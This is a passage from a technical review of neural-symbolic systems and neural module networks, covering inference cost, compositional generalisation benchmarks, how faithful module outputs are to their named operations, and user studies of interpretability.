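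A probabilistic logic program can take much more computation to run. Its sum over possible worlds is a case of weighted model counting. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* that this problem is #P-complete or worse for many probabilistic logics. #P is a class of counting problems, and nobody knows a fast method that solves the hardest of them in every case. Running a neural network takes time polynomial in its size, so no network of polynomial size can answer all such queries exactly unless #P = P, which most computer scientists doubt.

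Knowledge compilation does not remove this difficulty. Many calculations take time proportional to the size of the circuit, but Marra and colleagues point out that in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the formula. For one-digit addition, DeepProbLog took on average about 0.01 seconds to prepare a circuit and 0.002 seconds to evaluate it together with the neural network. For a simplified poker game, preparation took 1.3 seconds and evaluation 0.05 seconds. DeepProbLog reuses circuits, so it prepares one only once for each form of query. Training times can also rise quickly. When Manhaeve and colleagues taught DeepProbLog to sort lists, the time to reach full accuracy rose from 11 seconds with training lists of two numbers to 245 seconds with lists of six.

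DeepProbLog's work can grow quickly when it adds longer numbers. Its program for this task reads each row of digit images as a whole number and then adds the two numbers, so every pair of numbers with the right sum is a separate proof. The worst case is a sum made up only of nines. A sum of 99 has 100 proofs, and each further digit multiplies the count by ten.

A program that adds column by column needs far less computation. For a given digit in the sum and carry from the previous column, only ten pairs of digits fit, one for each value of the upper digit. The carry is 0 or 1, so each column has at most 20 cases, and the rightmost has ten because nothing is carried into it. The program only has to pass the probability of each carry to the next column.

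| Digits per number | Possible readings of the images | Proofs of the all-nines sum | Cases when adding by column (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 | 70 |
| 15 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 290 |

Both programs give the same exact probabilities, so the cost depends on how the programmer writes the rules as well as on the task. Some tasks have no convenient structure like the carry. Marra and colleagues accordingly argue that the difficulty of exact inference does not prove that these systems cannot scale.

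### Ways to reduce the cost, and what they do to explanations

Running a circuit faster on a GPU doesn't change the explanation for its answer. *KLay* (2024) presents a method that arranges a circuit in layers, so that a GPU can calculate all the sums or products in one layer together. Earlier researchers had concluded that such circuits had too few connections to run efficiently on GPUs. The method evaluates the same circuit, so the answer still has the same proofs with the same probabilities.

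More recent systems also move work to the GPU. *DPNL* (2026) describes three of them. Lobster compiles whole programs in Datalog, the language Scallop uses, to run on the GPU. Dolphin keeps the logical reasoning on the CPU but calculates probabilities and gradients on the GPU. DeepLog provides a more general framework for running circuits on the GPU. None of this changes the worst case. If the number of proofs grows tenfold with each added digit, a GPU that is a thousand times faster would allow only three more digits.

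The DPNL system explores combinations of concepts only as far as necessary, instead of first recording every way to reach the answer. For example, if the sum must be 8 and the system is trying 9 as the first digit, it can stop without considering the second digit. The probability can still be exact, but the system may not have a full list of proofs to show the user, so getting one may require a separate calculation.

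Scallop's option of keeping only the k most probable proofs saves work but may change the answer. Take again the two images that each show a 1 with probability 0.4, a 2 with probability 0.3 or a 3 with probability 0.3:

| Sum | Exact probability | With only the best proof (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The exact answer is 4, but with k = 1 the program would answer 2. With k = 3 it would get every probability right, because no sum here has more than three proofs. But for the sum 99, Scallop would drop 97 of the 100 proofs with k = 3, which matters most when the network is unsure of the digits. The three remaining proofs would fully explain the number that Scallop calculated, but not the probability that the rules imply.

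Other methods replace the exact calculation with an approximation. Marra and colleagues mention pseudo-likelihoods, which predict each variable from the others instead of calculating the probability of all of them together. Researchers have used them to train on protein-design data in which several thousand amino acids interact. But approximation can reduce accuracy or weaken the guarantees. Dickens and colleagues describe another option. Restricting the language to rules that allow fast exact inference keeps the proofs complete but limits what a programmer can write.

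A-NeSI, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a neural network to imitate the inference step. A-NeSI generates its own training data by drawing random probabilities for the concepts, sampling concepts from them and applying the rules to get the answer. The network learns to predict the answer from the probabilities. Each prediction takes one pass through the network, regardless of the number of proofs.

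This speed makes the prediction harder to explain, because a learned network replaces a step that was fully readable when the rules carried it out. The network's prediction can differ from what the rules imply, and it comes without a proof. A user can still run the rules on the most probable concepts and read the resulting proof, but that proof describes a different calculation from the one that produced the prediction.

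## Do they generalise to combinations they were not trained on?

A question can be new because it needs more steps than any question in training, because it combines parts that never appeared together in training, or because it applies a new rule to concepts the system already recognises. Systems that can handle one kind of new question often fail on another. How well a system does depends largely on which of its parts people wrote by hand and which it had to learn.

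### Longer programs

In a second experiment on SHAPES, Andreas and colleagues removed every question with a six-module layout from the training data. The module network then answered 89.7 percent of the six-module questions correctly, compared with 85.2 percent when training had included them. The rise may be chance, since SHAPES has so few different questions, but leaving out the longer layouts clearly did not lower accuracy. However, the network received the correct layout for each question, so the experiment tested only whether its modules still worked in longer layouts.

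PG+EE, which writes its own layouts, did much worse on a similar test. Johnson and colleagues trained it on CLEVR questions with short programs, averaging fewer than 16 operations, and tested it on longer ones. It scored 95.9 percent on short questions but only 55.3 percent on long ones. An end-to-end network trained on the same questions scored 64.3 percent on the long ones. The program generator had learned to write short programs. For a question about rubber things in front of a grey thing or in front of a sphere, it left out the second "in front of".

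Johnson and colleagues then retrained the generator on questions of all lengths, with only the answers as supervision, and left the modules unchanged. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8 percent. The modules could therefore already run many of the longer programs, but the generator had not been producing them.

A logic program avoids this problem if its rules apply to lists of any length. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums of one-digit numbers and tested it on three-digit numbers, changing only the rules. The convolutional network in their comparison could not do the new task because it had outputs only for sums from 0 to 18.

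DeepProbLog was somewhat less accurate on the longer numbers, which Manhaeve and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. Every extra digit is another chance to misread one. If a classifier reads each digit correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it reads all n digits correctly with probability pⁿ. DeepProbLog's 97.2 percent on one-digit sums corresponds to a p of about 0.986:

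| Digits per number | Images to read | All digits correct if p = 0.986 (%) | All digits correct if p = 0.999 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 91.9 | 99.4 |
| 15 | 30 | 65.5 | 97.0 |

Sorting requires even more reliable steps. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog the bubble sort algorithm, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, and had a neural network learn when to swap them. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 8 and 64 numbers with 100 percent accuracy. Sorting 64 numbers this way takes 2,016 comparisons, so a network that got 99.9 percent of them right would make at least one mistake on about 87 percent of lists. Near-perfect comparisons are realistic here because the inputs are numbers instead of images.

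Differentiable Forth, an earlier system that also lets neural networks fill gaps in a written program, scored 49.22 percent on lists of 8 and 20.65 percent on lists of 64 after training on lists of 4. It scored 100 percent on both after training on lists of 2 or 3. It had the same kind of algorithm as DeepProbLog, so the comparison measures how well the two systems train and doesn't show that a written algorithm generalises better than a learned one.

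### New pairs of objects

Bahdanau and colleagues built a dataset called SQOOP to test whether a system can answer questions about new pairs of familiar objects. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 possible objects and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. Both objects in the question are always in the image, so a system cannot answer just by checking whether they are present.

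In the hardest version, training pairs each first object with only one second object. For instance, every training question that starts with A might ask about its position relative to B. This leaves 144 different questions for training and 4,896 for testing. The training set has a million examples in every version, so the easier versions have more varied questions but not more examples.

The best module network made almost no errors, even on the hardest version. MAC, the end-to-end network that repeats one kind of step, got 13.7 percent of the questions wrong on average. FiLM, an end-to-end network that uses the question to rescale its image features, got 34.7 percent wrong. Both got fewer than 1 percent wrong when training covered every pair, so they could learn the task.

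Using modules was not enough to achieve this. Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in two different ways:

```
tree:    left-of( A(image), B(image) )
chain:   left-of( B( A(image) ) )
```

The tree generalised almost perfectly, while the chain did barely better than guessing on the hardest version. This is probably because their modules receive different inputs. Suppose training pairs A only with B, and C only with D. In a tree, the module for D always receives the image, so it performs the same task when a test question pairs A with D. In a chain, the module for D was trained on the output of the module for C but now receives the output of the module for A. When Bahdanau and colleagues also gave every module in the chain direct access to the image, the chain did about as well as the end-to-end networks.

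### When the structure has to be learned

The tree was an advantage that the researchers had supplied. To see whether a network could find it, Bahdanau and colleagues let training choose between the tree and the chain, with different starting probabilities. They tried two module designs. Residual modules have separate weights for each word, while Find modules share most of their weights. These are the results on the hardest version:

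| Starting probability of the tree | Residual: final probability | Residual: errors (%) | Find: final probability | Find: errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.00 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

When each first object appeared with only one other in training, networks that started with a low probability of using the tree never moved to it. Even 0.1 is a generous starting probability, because realistic questions have far more than two possible layouts. Training does little to move a network from the chain to the tree, because a chain can also learn to answer the training questions. The chain's weakness appears only on pairs left out of training, so training cannot correct it. When each first object appeared with 18 others, three of the five Residual networks that started at 0.1 did move to the tree.

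The networks had similar trouble learning which word each module should use. When the tree was fixed but the assignment of words was learned, the error rate on the hardest version was 27.2 percent, worse than MAC's. When the training questions paired each first object with two others, nine of ten runs became almost perfect, while only one of ten MAC runs succeeded. A little more variety in the training questions can therefore replace some of the supplied structure.

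MAC, an end-to-end network, can learn by itself to divide the work as the tree does, but it does so unreliably. In 3 of 15 runs on the hardest version, its error rate was about 0.5 percent, and in those runs one step focused on the first object and another on the second.

### New kinds of question

SQOOP's questions all have the same form. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) recombined the more varied phrases of CLEVR's questions. Some CLEVR questions refer to an object as "the same size as the brown cube", and others compare two objects, but no CLEVR question does both. The CLOSURE dataset has seven tests of such missing combinations and uses CLEVR's images.

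Bahdanau and colleagues tested two kinds of module. Tensor-NMN uses the modules of PG+EE, which pass a large grid of numbers to each other. Their new design, Vector-NMN, passes a single list of numbers instead, and every module also receives the image. Both module networks ran once with layouts from a program generator and once with the correct layouts. This table averages the scores for three tests that use "and" or "or" and for the other four:

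| System | Layouts | Tests with "and" or "or" (%) | Other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | none | 37 | 72 |
| MAC | none | 70 | 77 |
| NS-VQA | predicted | 51 | 97 |
| Tensor-NMN | predicted | 32 | 89 |
| Tensor-NMN | correct | 53 | 90 |
| Vector-NMN | predicted | 48 | 96 |
| Vector-NMN | correct | 89 | 99 |

The program generator was a major weakness. NS-VQA runs fixed code on a table of objects, so its operations work in any order. But it failed about half of the questions with "and" or "or" because the generator wrote the wrong programs for them. MAC, which doesn't use programs, did better on these questions but worse on the other four tests.

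Tensor-NMN also often failed even with the correct layouts. This second weakness is a more serious problem for the idea of reusable parts, because if an "or" module works only with the inputs it was trained on, "or" is a poor description of what it learned. Bahdanau and colleagues do not know why such modules generalised almost perfectly on SQOOP but not here.

They suspected that the large grids were to blame, and further experiments pointed to the step that reduces each grid to a single list. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, objects that the size of the modules' outputs may not be the whole explanation, because Vector-NMN also differs in that its modules share weights and receive the image. Vector-NMN is also harder to inspect than a network with attention maps, because its lists do not show which region a module has selected.

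A few examples of the new questions repaired most of the failures. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 examples for each of the seven tests, with answers but no programs. NS-VQA then scored at least 99.5 percent on six tests but only 51.2 percent on the seventh, which combines a position and a matching property with "and". The generator never tried a correct program for this test, so reinforcement learning had none to reward. When the new examples included correct programs, NS-VQA scored 100 percent on it. MAC reached 93 percent on the same test without any programs, but stayed between 80 and 84 percent on the two comparison tests.

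Success on CLOSURE would be only a minimum requirement for generalisation. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* points out that CLOSURE's questions are no more complex than CLEVR's, so a system could pass all seven tests and still fail on longer questions.

### New colours for familiar shapes

CoGenT keeps the question types the same but changes which colours some shapes can have. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In testing, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any colour in both.

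PG+EE scored 96.6 percent with the familiar colours and 73.7 percent with the swapped ones. The end-to-end network that Johnson and colleagues used for comparison fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent, so PG+EE's lead shrank from 16.3 points to 5.0. On questions about shape or colour, it had no lead. Johnson and colleagues explain that training without red cubes does not require a network to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape.

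D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, confirmed that correct layouts do not solve this problem. With every layout supplied, Vector-NMN's accuracy still fell from 98.0 to 73.2 percent. It answered only 40 percent of questions about an object's shape correctly. A network that recognised spheres but used colour to tell cubes from cylinders would score about a third, so Vector-NMN may have been doing something similar.

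Some designs lose less accuracy on new combinations. The model in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), which follows the grammatical structure of the question, fell from 97.35 to 83.50 percent. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, more supervision from programs and carefully chosen extra training data also reduce the problem but do not remove it.

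Extra training data helps only if it adds variety that the original data lacked. D'Amario and colleagues trained module networks on coloured digits of different sizes and brightness, using only some of the 450 possible combinations. Ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones. Ruis and Lake added 150 adverbs to the original four in gSCAN, a dataset of commands for an agent in a simple grid world. An ordinary network still did not generalise, and a modular network improved only on tests that resembled the added examples.

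### How finely should the work be divided?

D'Amario and colleagues used the coloured digits to compare three designs: one module for all colours and shapes, one for colours and another for shapes, and a separate one for every colour and every shape. Grouping related tasks worked best, and the designs differed by up to about 15 percentage points. The division mattered most in the image encoder, which first turns the image into features, although most module networks use a single encoder for everything.

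On CoGenT, giving Vector-NMN a separate encoder for each group of tasks raised its accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2 to 77.3 percent. Its accuracy on questions about shape rose from 40 to 52 percent. This may be because a shared encoder has to preserve colour for the colour questions, which leaves colour available as a misleading clue to shape. But using separate encoders lowered accuracy on the familiar colours from 98.0 to 94.4 percent.

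The same finer division can help with unfamiliar objects, but it made Vector-NMN worse on all seven CLOSURE tests, which use unfamiliar questions. On the three tests with "and" or "or", its average accuracy fell from 89 to 67 percent, even with correct layouts. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more separate parts allow a greater variety of networks, so a new layout may differ more from those in training.

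They also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that each object appeared with only one partner in the training images. The tree networks, which had been almost perfect, scored 84 or 88.5 percent, depending on the module design. They still beat FiLM (77 percent) and MAC (66 percent), but only the tree networks had been given the correct layout.

### What the rules cannot guarantee

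A rule for addition works for every combination of digits, but a network may misread a familiar digit in an unfamiliar combination. This is unlikely in standard MNIST addition, where the network receives each digit as a separate image. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, put up to three digits in one image and gave only their sum as a label. Their system, DeepObjectLog, divides the image into candidate objects. It then estimates how likely each candidate is to be a real object and which digit it shows, and passes these probabilities to a ProbLog program.

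Colamonaco and colleagues trained on 75 percent of the digit combinations and tested on the rest. They also tested images with four or five digits:

| System | Familiar combinations (%) | New combinations (%) | Four digits (%) | Five digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 79.9 | 3.4 | 22.2 | 13.2 |
| Neural network with candidate objects | 98.9 | 13.3 | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| The same with a transformer | 95.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 18.4 |
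| Logic program without candidate objects | 90.7 | 35.8 | not applicable | not applicable |
| DeepObjectLog | 94.3 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 44.1 |

DeepObjectLog did well on new combinations because it had both logical rules and a way to divide the image into objects. The logic program without candidate objects used the same rules but scored only 35.8 percent. The purely neural networks that divided the image into objects but had no rules also did worse than DeepObjectLog.

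Its accuracy fell faster with more digits than compounding errors alone would predict. Its score of 69.7 percent with four digits corresponds to about 91 percent per digit. At that rate it would score 64 percent with five digits, but it scored 44. The network apparently reads each digit less accurately as the image becomes more crowded, and no rule for addition can correct for that.

### New rules over known concepts

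A programmer can also give a trained system a rule for an answer that never appeared in training. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by training DeepObjectLog on pictures of some types of poker hand and then supplying the rules for others. It classified 72 percent of the new hands correctly, though results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 17 points). The logic program without candidate objects scored 0.5 percent. The neural networks could not classify the new types because they have outputs only for the types in their training labels.

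A new rule can still fail if the network learned the wrong concepts. If it consistently swapped kings and queens, a rule for three of a kind would work, but a rule that required a king would not.

### Comparisons with pretrained models

Colamonaco and colleagues also gave the new digit combinations to two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The better one scored 59.9 percent, compared with 90 percent for DeepObjectLog. The researchers say the comparison is not strictly fair, because neither model was trained on the task. The models are also small and date from 2023 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

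Large pretrained models may be a more useful source of concepts for written rules than networks trained through the program. Stein and colleagues added a little noise to the images in several tasks. On handwritten formulas, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for systems that trained their own network through the program, and by 6 points when a multimodal model supplied the concepts. On leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points, respectively. The noise did not affect the programs, so the difference came from the networks that read the images.

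Stein and colleagues think the trained networks had memorised peculiarities of their datasets. In one example, a handwritten digit looks more like a 1 than a 2. The multimodal model Gemini classified it as a 1, while Scallop's network classified it as a 2, which was the correct label. Such memorisation raises scores on the original dataset but doesn't help with new images. The multimodal models improved with size, and the smallest did worse than Scallop's trained networks on CLEVR and the family relationships.

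## Do the visible steps of a module network show what it did, and do they help people?

For several years, the evidence that modules perform the operations they are named for came mostly from a few example maps. Subramanian and colleagues instead measured how well each module's output agrees with human annotations, which they call module-wise faithfulness. For 536 NLVR2 examples, experts drew boxes around everything each module in the layout should have selected. For 215 DROP questions, annotators marked the passage words each module should have selected. The networks received the correct layouts for this test, so a wrong layout could not cause a wrong output.

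### How to score a module

The network for NLVR2 builds on LXMERT, a pretrained end-to-end model that processes text and images together. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and each module gives every box a probability. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5. The selection is correct if the area the box shares with one the experts drew is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

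Suppose a picture shows three dogs, and find[dogs] selects four boxes, two of which each match a different dog. Its precision, the share of its selections that are correct, is 2/4. Its recall, the share of the dogs it found, is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 + 0.67), or about 0.57. A perfect module would average about 0.89 instead of 1, because the detector does not always propose a suitable box.

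On DROP, a module spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the passage, and the score depends on how much weight falls on each phrase that the annotators marked:

```
score = − Σ over marked phrases s of  ln( total weight on the words of s )
```

Here a lower score is better. If a passage mentions two field goals and find[field goal] puts half its weight on each, the score is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, which is the best possible score for two phrases. If the module puts 0.98 of its weight on the longest field goal and 0.01 on the other, the score is 0.02 + 4.61 = 4.63.

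### High accuracy, low faithfulness

Subramanian and colleagues trained six versions of the NLVR2 network, which differ in their count module and in two further remedies:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness of all modules (F1) | Faithfulness of `find` (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT (end-to-end) | 71.7 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Plain sum | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
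| Light count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Light count, context hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Light count, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Light count, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Best possible with the detector's boxes | not applicable | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The network with the flexible count module was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but only 7 percent of the boxes its modules selected were correct when Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the examples. A user could not have detected this problem from the network's accuracy. In one example, the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the count module still gave the correct count of three.

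The size of the problem depends on the scoring method. If each use of a module counts separately, the flexible network scores 0.39 and the best one 0.55. If a module loses no precision for selecting a box that partly overlaps the right one, the scores are 0.25 and 0.62. The ranking is more reliable than any single score because the best network scored highest under every method.

A low score also doesn't always mean that a module is doing a different job from the one it is named for. The average score was 0.71 for find[dogs] but 0.05 for "safety pin", a rare object in the dataset. A module that looks for safety pins and fails to recognise them is inaccurate, but its name still describes its job. The scoring does not distinguish this kind of failure from one where the module is doing another module's job.

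### Why modules do each other's work

In the layout `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, find is meant to select all the dogs and filter to keep only the black ones. If find selects only the black dogs, filter removes nothing and the count is still correct. Training on the answer alone therefore does not penalize this division of labour.

The flexible count module makes this worse because it receives the image features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. It passes them through a small neural network, which can learn to recognise black dogs by itself. Training then puts little pressure on the earlier modules to select the right boxes.

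Subramanian and colleagues tried a count module that just adds up the probabilities. It has nothing to learn, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the outputs of find and filter. This raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. A plain sum can count a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it. It can also count one dog where there is none, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each add up to one. A light count module with fewer than 300 parameters, which also doesn't receive the image features, learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy and was just as faithful as the plain sum.

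Information can also leak through the words, as it can in Stack-NMN. In `filter[red](find[car])`, find is supposed to use only the word "car", but LXMERT's vector for "car" can also encode that the car is red. The find module may then select only red cars, which makes filter redundant. For a sentence about llamas eating, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating and these were not.

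The remedy is to blank out every word the module is not supposed to use before LXMERT encodes the sentence. With those words hidden, the `find` module selected the llamas. Across the dataset, faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Some of the hidden context had evidently been helping the network answer correctly.

Subramanian and colleagues also raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36, without losing accuracy, by pretraining the find and filter modules. They used questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs, for which the correct boxes are known. Combining pretraining with hiding the context raised faithfulness to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 points below that of the flexible network. The find module improved most. On relocate, which often has to locate small things such as a tongue, the best network scored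 lower than the flexible one (0.21 against 0.27), although it scored higher when the researchers pooled the examples.

Even the best version reaches only about half of the possible score. Its layout gives users a much better account of its steps than they get from the flexible network, but many of the boxes are still likely to be wrong.

### The same problem in text

On DROP, the extract-answer module bypasses the readable modules. It can also make them worse, because they do not train on the questions it answers.

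Modules also learn to do the work of missing modules. Without a module for finding the largest number, the layout for a question about the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to select only the longest touchdown instead of all of them. In one passage, a `find` module trained this way missed a 2-yard touchdown.

The table shows how three changes affected the networks. The answer score is DROP's F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

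| Change | Answer score (higher is better) | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove extract-answer | 63.5 → 60.8 | 9.5 → 6.9 |
| Add training labels for the steps that find numbers and dates | 65.3 → 65.7 | 11.2 → 6.5 |
| Remove the sorting and comparison modules | 65.7 → 63.8 | 6.5 → 8.4 |

The automatically generated labels for numbers and dates gave the most benefit for the effort. They made the answers slightly better and also improved modules that had no labels. For example, the score of `find` improved from 13.7 to 7.6 (lower is better), probably because a module that has to select the right numbers is easier to train if `find` passes it the right events.

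The remedies for both datasets either limit what a module can do or train it with extra labels. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* describes this as a trade-off, since restricted modules learn less and extra labels require annotation. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) also uses labels as module inputs. Early in training, modules often receive the correct outputs of earlier steps, and the network's own outputs gradually replace them. However, the correct output is not available for every module.

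Modules can apparently also learn their intended jobs without such help. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* reports that Liu and colleagues adapted the modules of PG+EE to mark regions of an image and found that they mostly did what their names describe. Since all these modules share one output format, the researchers could attach the final module to any intermediate step and see which region that step had selected. One module had become a preparatory step for others instead of doing its own job. The task may explain the better result, because a whole marked region provides much more information about the modules' mistakes than a single number or a "yes" does.

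### Do faithful modules generalise better?

Subramanian and colleagues found that more faithful module networks generalised no better on NLVR2, and that the least faithful one tended to generalise best. One would expect the reverse, because a find module that also does the work of filter should fail when a new question uses find on its own. They ran three tests: training on layouts of up to seven modules and testing on longer ones, training on layouts with at most one filter and testing on layouts with several, and testing a pair of modules that had never appeared together in training.

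On DROP, the result was the opposite. The training questions asked for maximums or whether one number was greater than another, and the test questions asked for minimums or whether one was smaller. With correct layouts, the network scored 32.3 without labels for the modules' outputs and 78.3 with them.

A shortcut in the find module explains why this test is so hard. If find has learned to select only the longest field goal, the network still answers questions about the longest correctly. When a new question asks for the shortest, the minimum module receives only the longest field goal and returns it.

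These results don't settle whether faithfulness itself helps. On NLVR2, the most faithful network was still wrong so often that its modules may not have been reusable either. On DROP, the extra labels directly taught the network to find numbers, a skill the test questions required, so they might have raised the score just by teaching that skill.

*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to improve the modules without labelling their outputs. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "What were the field goals?" both begin with find[field goal], so the module should select the same words for both. An ordinary module network often selects different ones, because the language model encodes "field goal" differently in the two questions. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such differences. The penalty requires neither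 the second question's answer nor the correct output of find, so they could generate that question from a template.

The overall faithfulness score improved from 46.3 to 13.0. (The two papers seem to calculate the overall score differently, so these values are not comparable with those above.) The answers improved too, including on two kinds of layout that Gupta and colleagues had kept out of training. MTMSN is an end-to-end network:

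| Test questions | Usual training | With paired questions | MTMSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar layouts | 70.3 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| New layouts with addition or subtraction | 29.5 | 47.2 | 44.1 |
| New layouts that filter, then take the largest or smallest | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.3 |

The lead over MTMSN on the new layouts could be due to chance, because these test sets are small. When Gupta and colleagues supplied the correct layouts, the scores rose to 54.7 and 71.5, and the lead became statistically significant. The part of the network that produces the layouts was again a weak point.

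A smaller experiment shows that a module can be consistent across paired questions without being faithful. When the pairs covered only "longest" and "how many", the find module could avoid the penalty by always selecting the longest field goal, and its faithfulness score hardly improved (from 110.4 to 99.2). Once the pairs also covered "shortest", this no longer worked, because one field goal can't usually be both the longest and the shortest. The faithfulness score improved to 25.9, and the answer score on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8. This is the clearest evidence that correcting a module for one kind of question can help with another kind that uses it.

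### Does the answer depend on the displayed steps?

Even when the boxes are correct, the later modules may not have used them. To test whether they did, an experimenter has to change an intermediate output and see whether the answer changes accordingly, for example by erasing one dog from the output of find and checking whether the count falls by one. With the plain sum, the count falls by exactly the probability erased, but with the flexible count module it may not fall at all.

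In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 language models that fill in a checklist or another written structure before they answer. In each task, a fixed rule determines which answer follows from the structure. In a fact-checking task, the models' answers agreed with their own checklists 72 percent of the time on average, but they agreed both before and after an edit to the checklist only 49 percent of the time. When the task was to trace a computer program step by step, the largest model's agreement fell from 74 to 16 percent. It apparently worked out the result from the program itself and ignored the edited trace.

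Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule. The gap shrank to less than three percentage points in most cases. Part of the original gap had a harmless explanation, since some models are bad at applying the rule. But in the program-tracing task, the tool worked because it prevented the models from using the shortcut. Language models are very different from module networks, but this remedy resembles the plain sum because in both cases the last step can use only the displayed values.

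DeepProbLog has this property by design. Marra and colleagues therefore consider such explanations faithful to the symbolic computation, but note that the explanations do not cover how the network arrived at its symbols.

Other recent measurements are less demanding. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) scores models that produce pieces of an image as part of their reasoning. A separate model, GPT-4o, judges whether the pieces support the answer and whether it can answer the question from the pieces alone. A model could pass both tests without having used the pieces to reach its answer.

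### What users made of Stack-NMN

An explanation also has to be useful to someone. Hu and colleagues introduced Stack-NMN, the module network that learns without expert layouts, and knew of no earlier study of whether people find such networks easier to understand. They compared Stack-NMN with MAC, the end-to-end network that also works in steps but has no named modules. The participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

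In one experiment, workers viewed 200 examples from each model. Each example showed the image regions and words that received attention at each step, along with the final answer. Workers rated how clearly they understood what the model was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other experiment, they predicted whether the model's answer would be right without seeing that answer. Half of the 200 examples here were failures, so guessing would score 50 percent.

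| Model | Clarity (1 to 4) | Failures and successes predicted correctly (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 | 47.6 to 61.4 |
| Stack-NMN without them | 3.33 | 62.5 | 55.8 to 69.2 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 | 49.6 to 63.4 |

The difference in clarity between MAC and both versions of Stack-NMN is convincing. The gap is at least 0.87. Hu and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratings, but with 200 independent ratings per model, the margin on that gap could not be much more than 0.3. The cause of the gap is less certain. MAC takes more steps on average than Stack-NMN, so its displays were longer. They also lacked names such as "Find", and such names may make a step feel clear whether or not they are accurate.

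The evidence on prediction is much weaker. All three intervals overlap, and only the one for Stack-NMN without expert layouts excludes 50 percent. That model leads MAC by 6 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points if the samples are independent. The study therefore shows that people could predict this model's failures somewhat better than by guessing, but not that they could predict them better than MAC's.

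Even a true rate of 62.5 percent would have limited practical use. Stack-NMN without expert layouts gets 7 percent of CLEVR questions wrong, or 70 in 1,000. If a user judged right and wrong answers equally well, they would suspect about 44 of those 70 wrong answers but also about 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one in nine of the suspected answers would be wrong.

The version with expert layouts got the highest ratings for clarity and the lowest score for prediction. This result led Hu and colleagues to suspect that its intuitive layouts are plausible but not faithful. Their suspicion fits what Subramanian and colleagues later found in networks that received correct layouts.

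Other explanations are possible. An expert layout looks sensible even when the model's answer is wrong, whereas a layout generated by the model may look odd on the questions it gets wrong. The two versions also failed on different questions. The version with expert layouts fails half as often, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The differences may also be due to chance, since the two versions differ by 8 points in prediction, again with a margin of nearly 10, and by only 0.14 in clarity. A study with the same questions for every model and several times as many examples could distinguish these possibilities.

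*Summarization Programs* (2022) tested whether people could predict the behaviour of a system that summarises documents by running small programs made of neural modules. Participants were better at predicting which programs it would use on 31 new examples after seeing the programs for 10 others. But there were only three participants, all of whom had co-written the paper, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

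### Do attention maps help with other networks?

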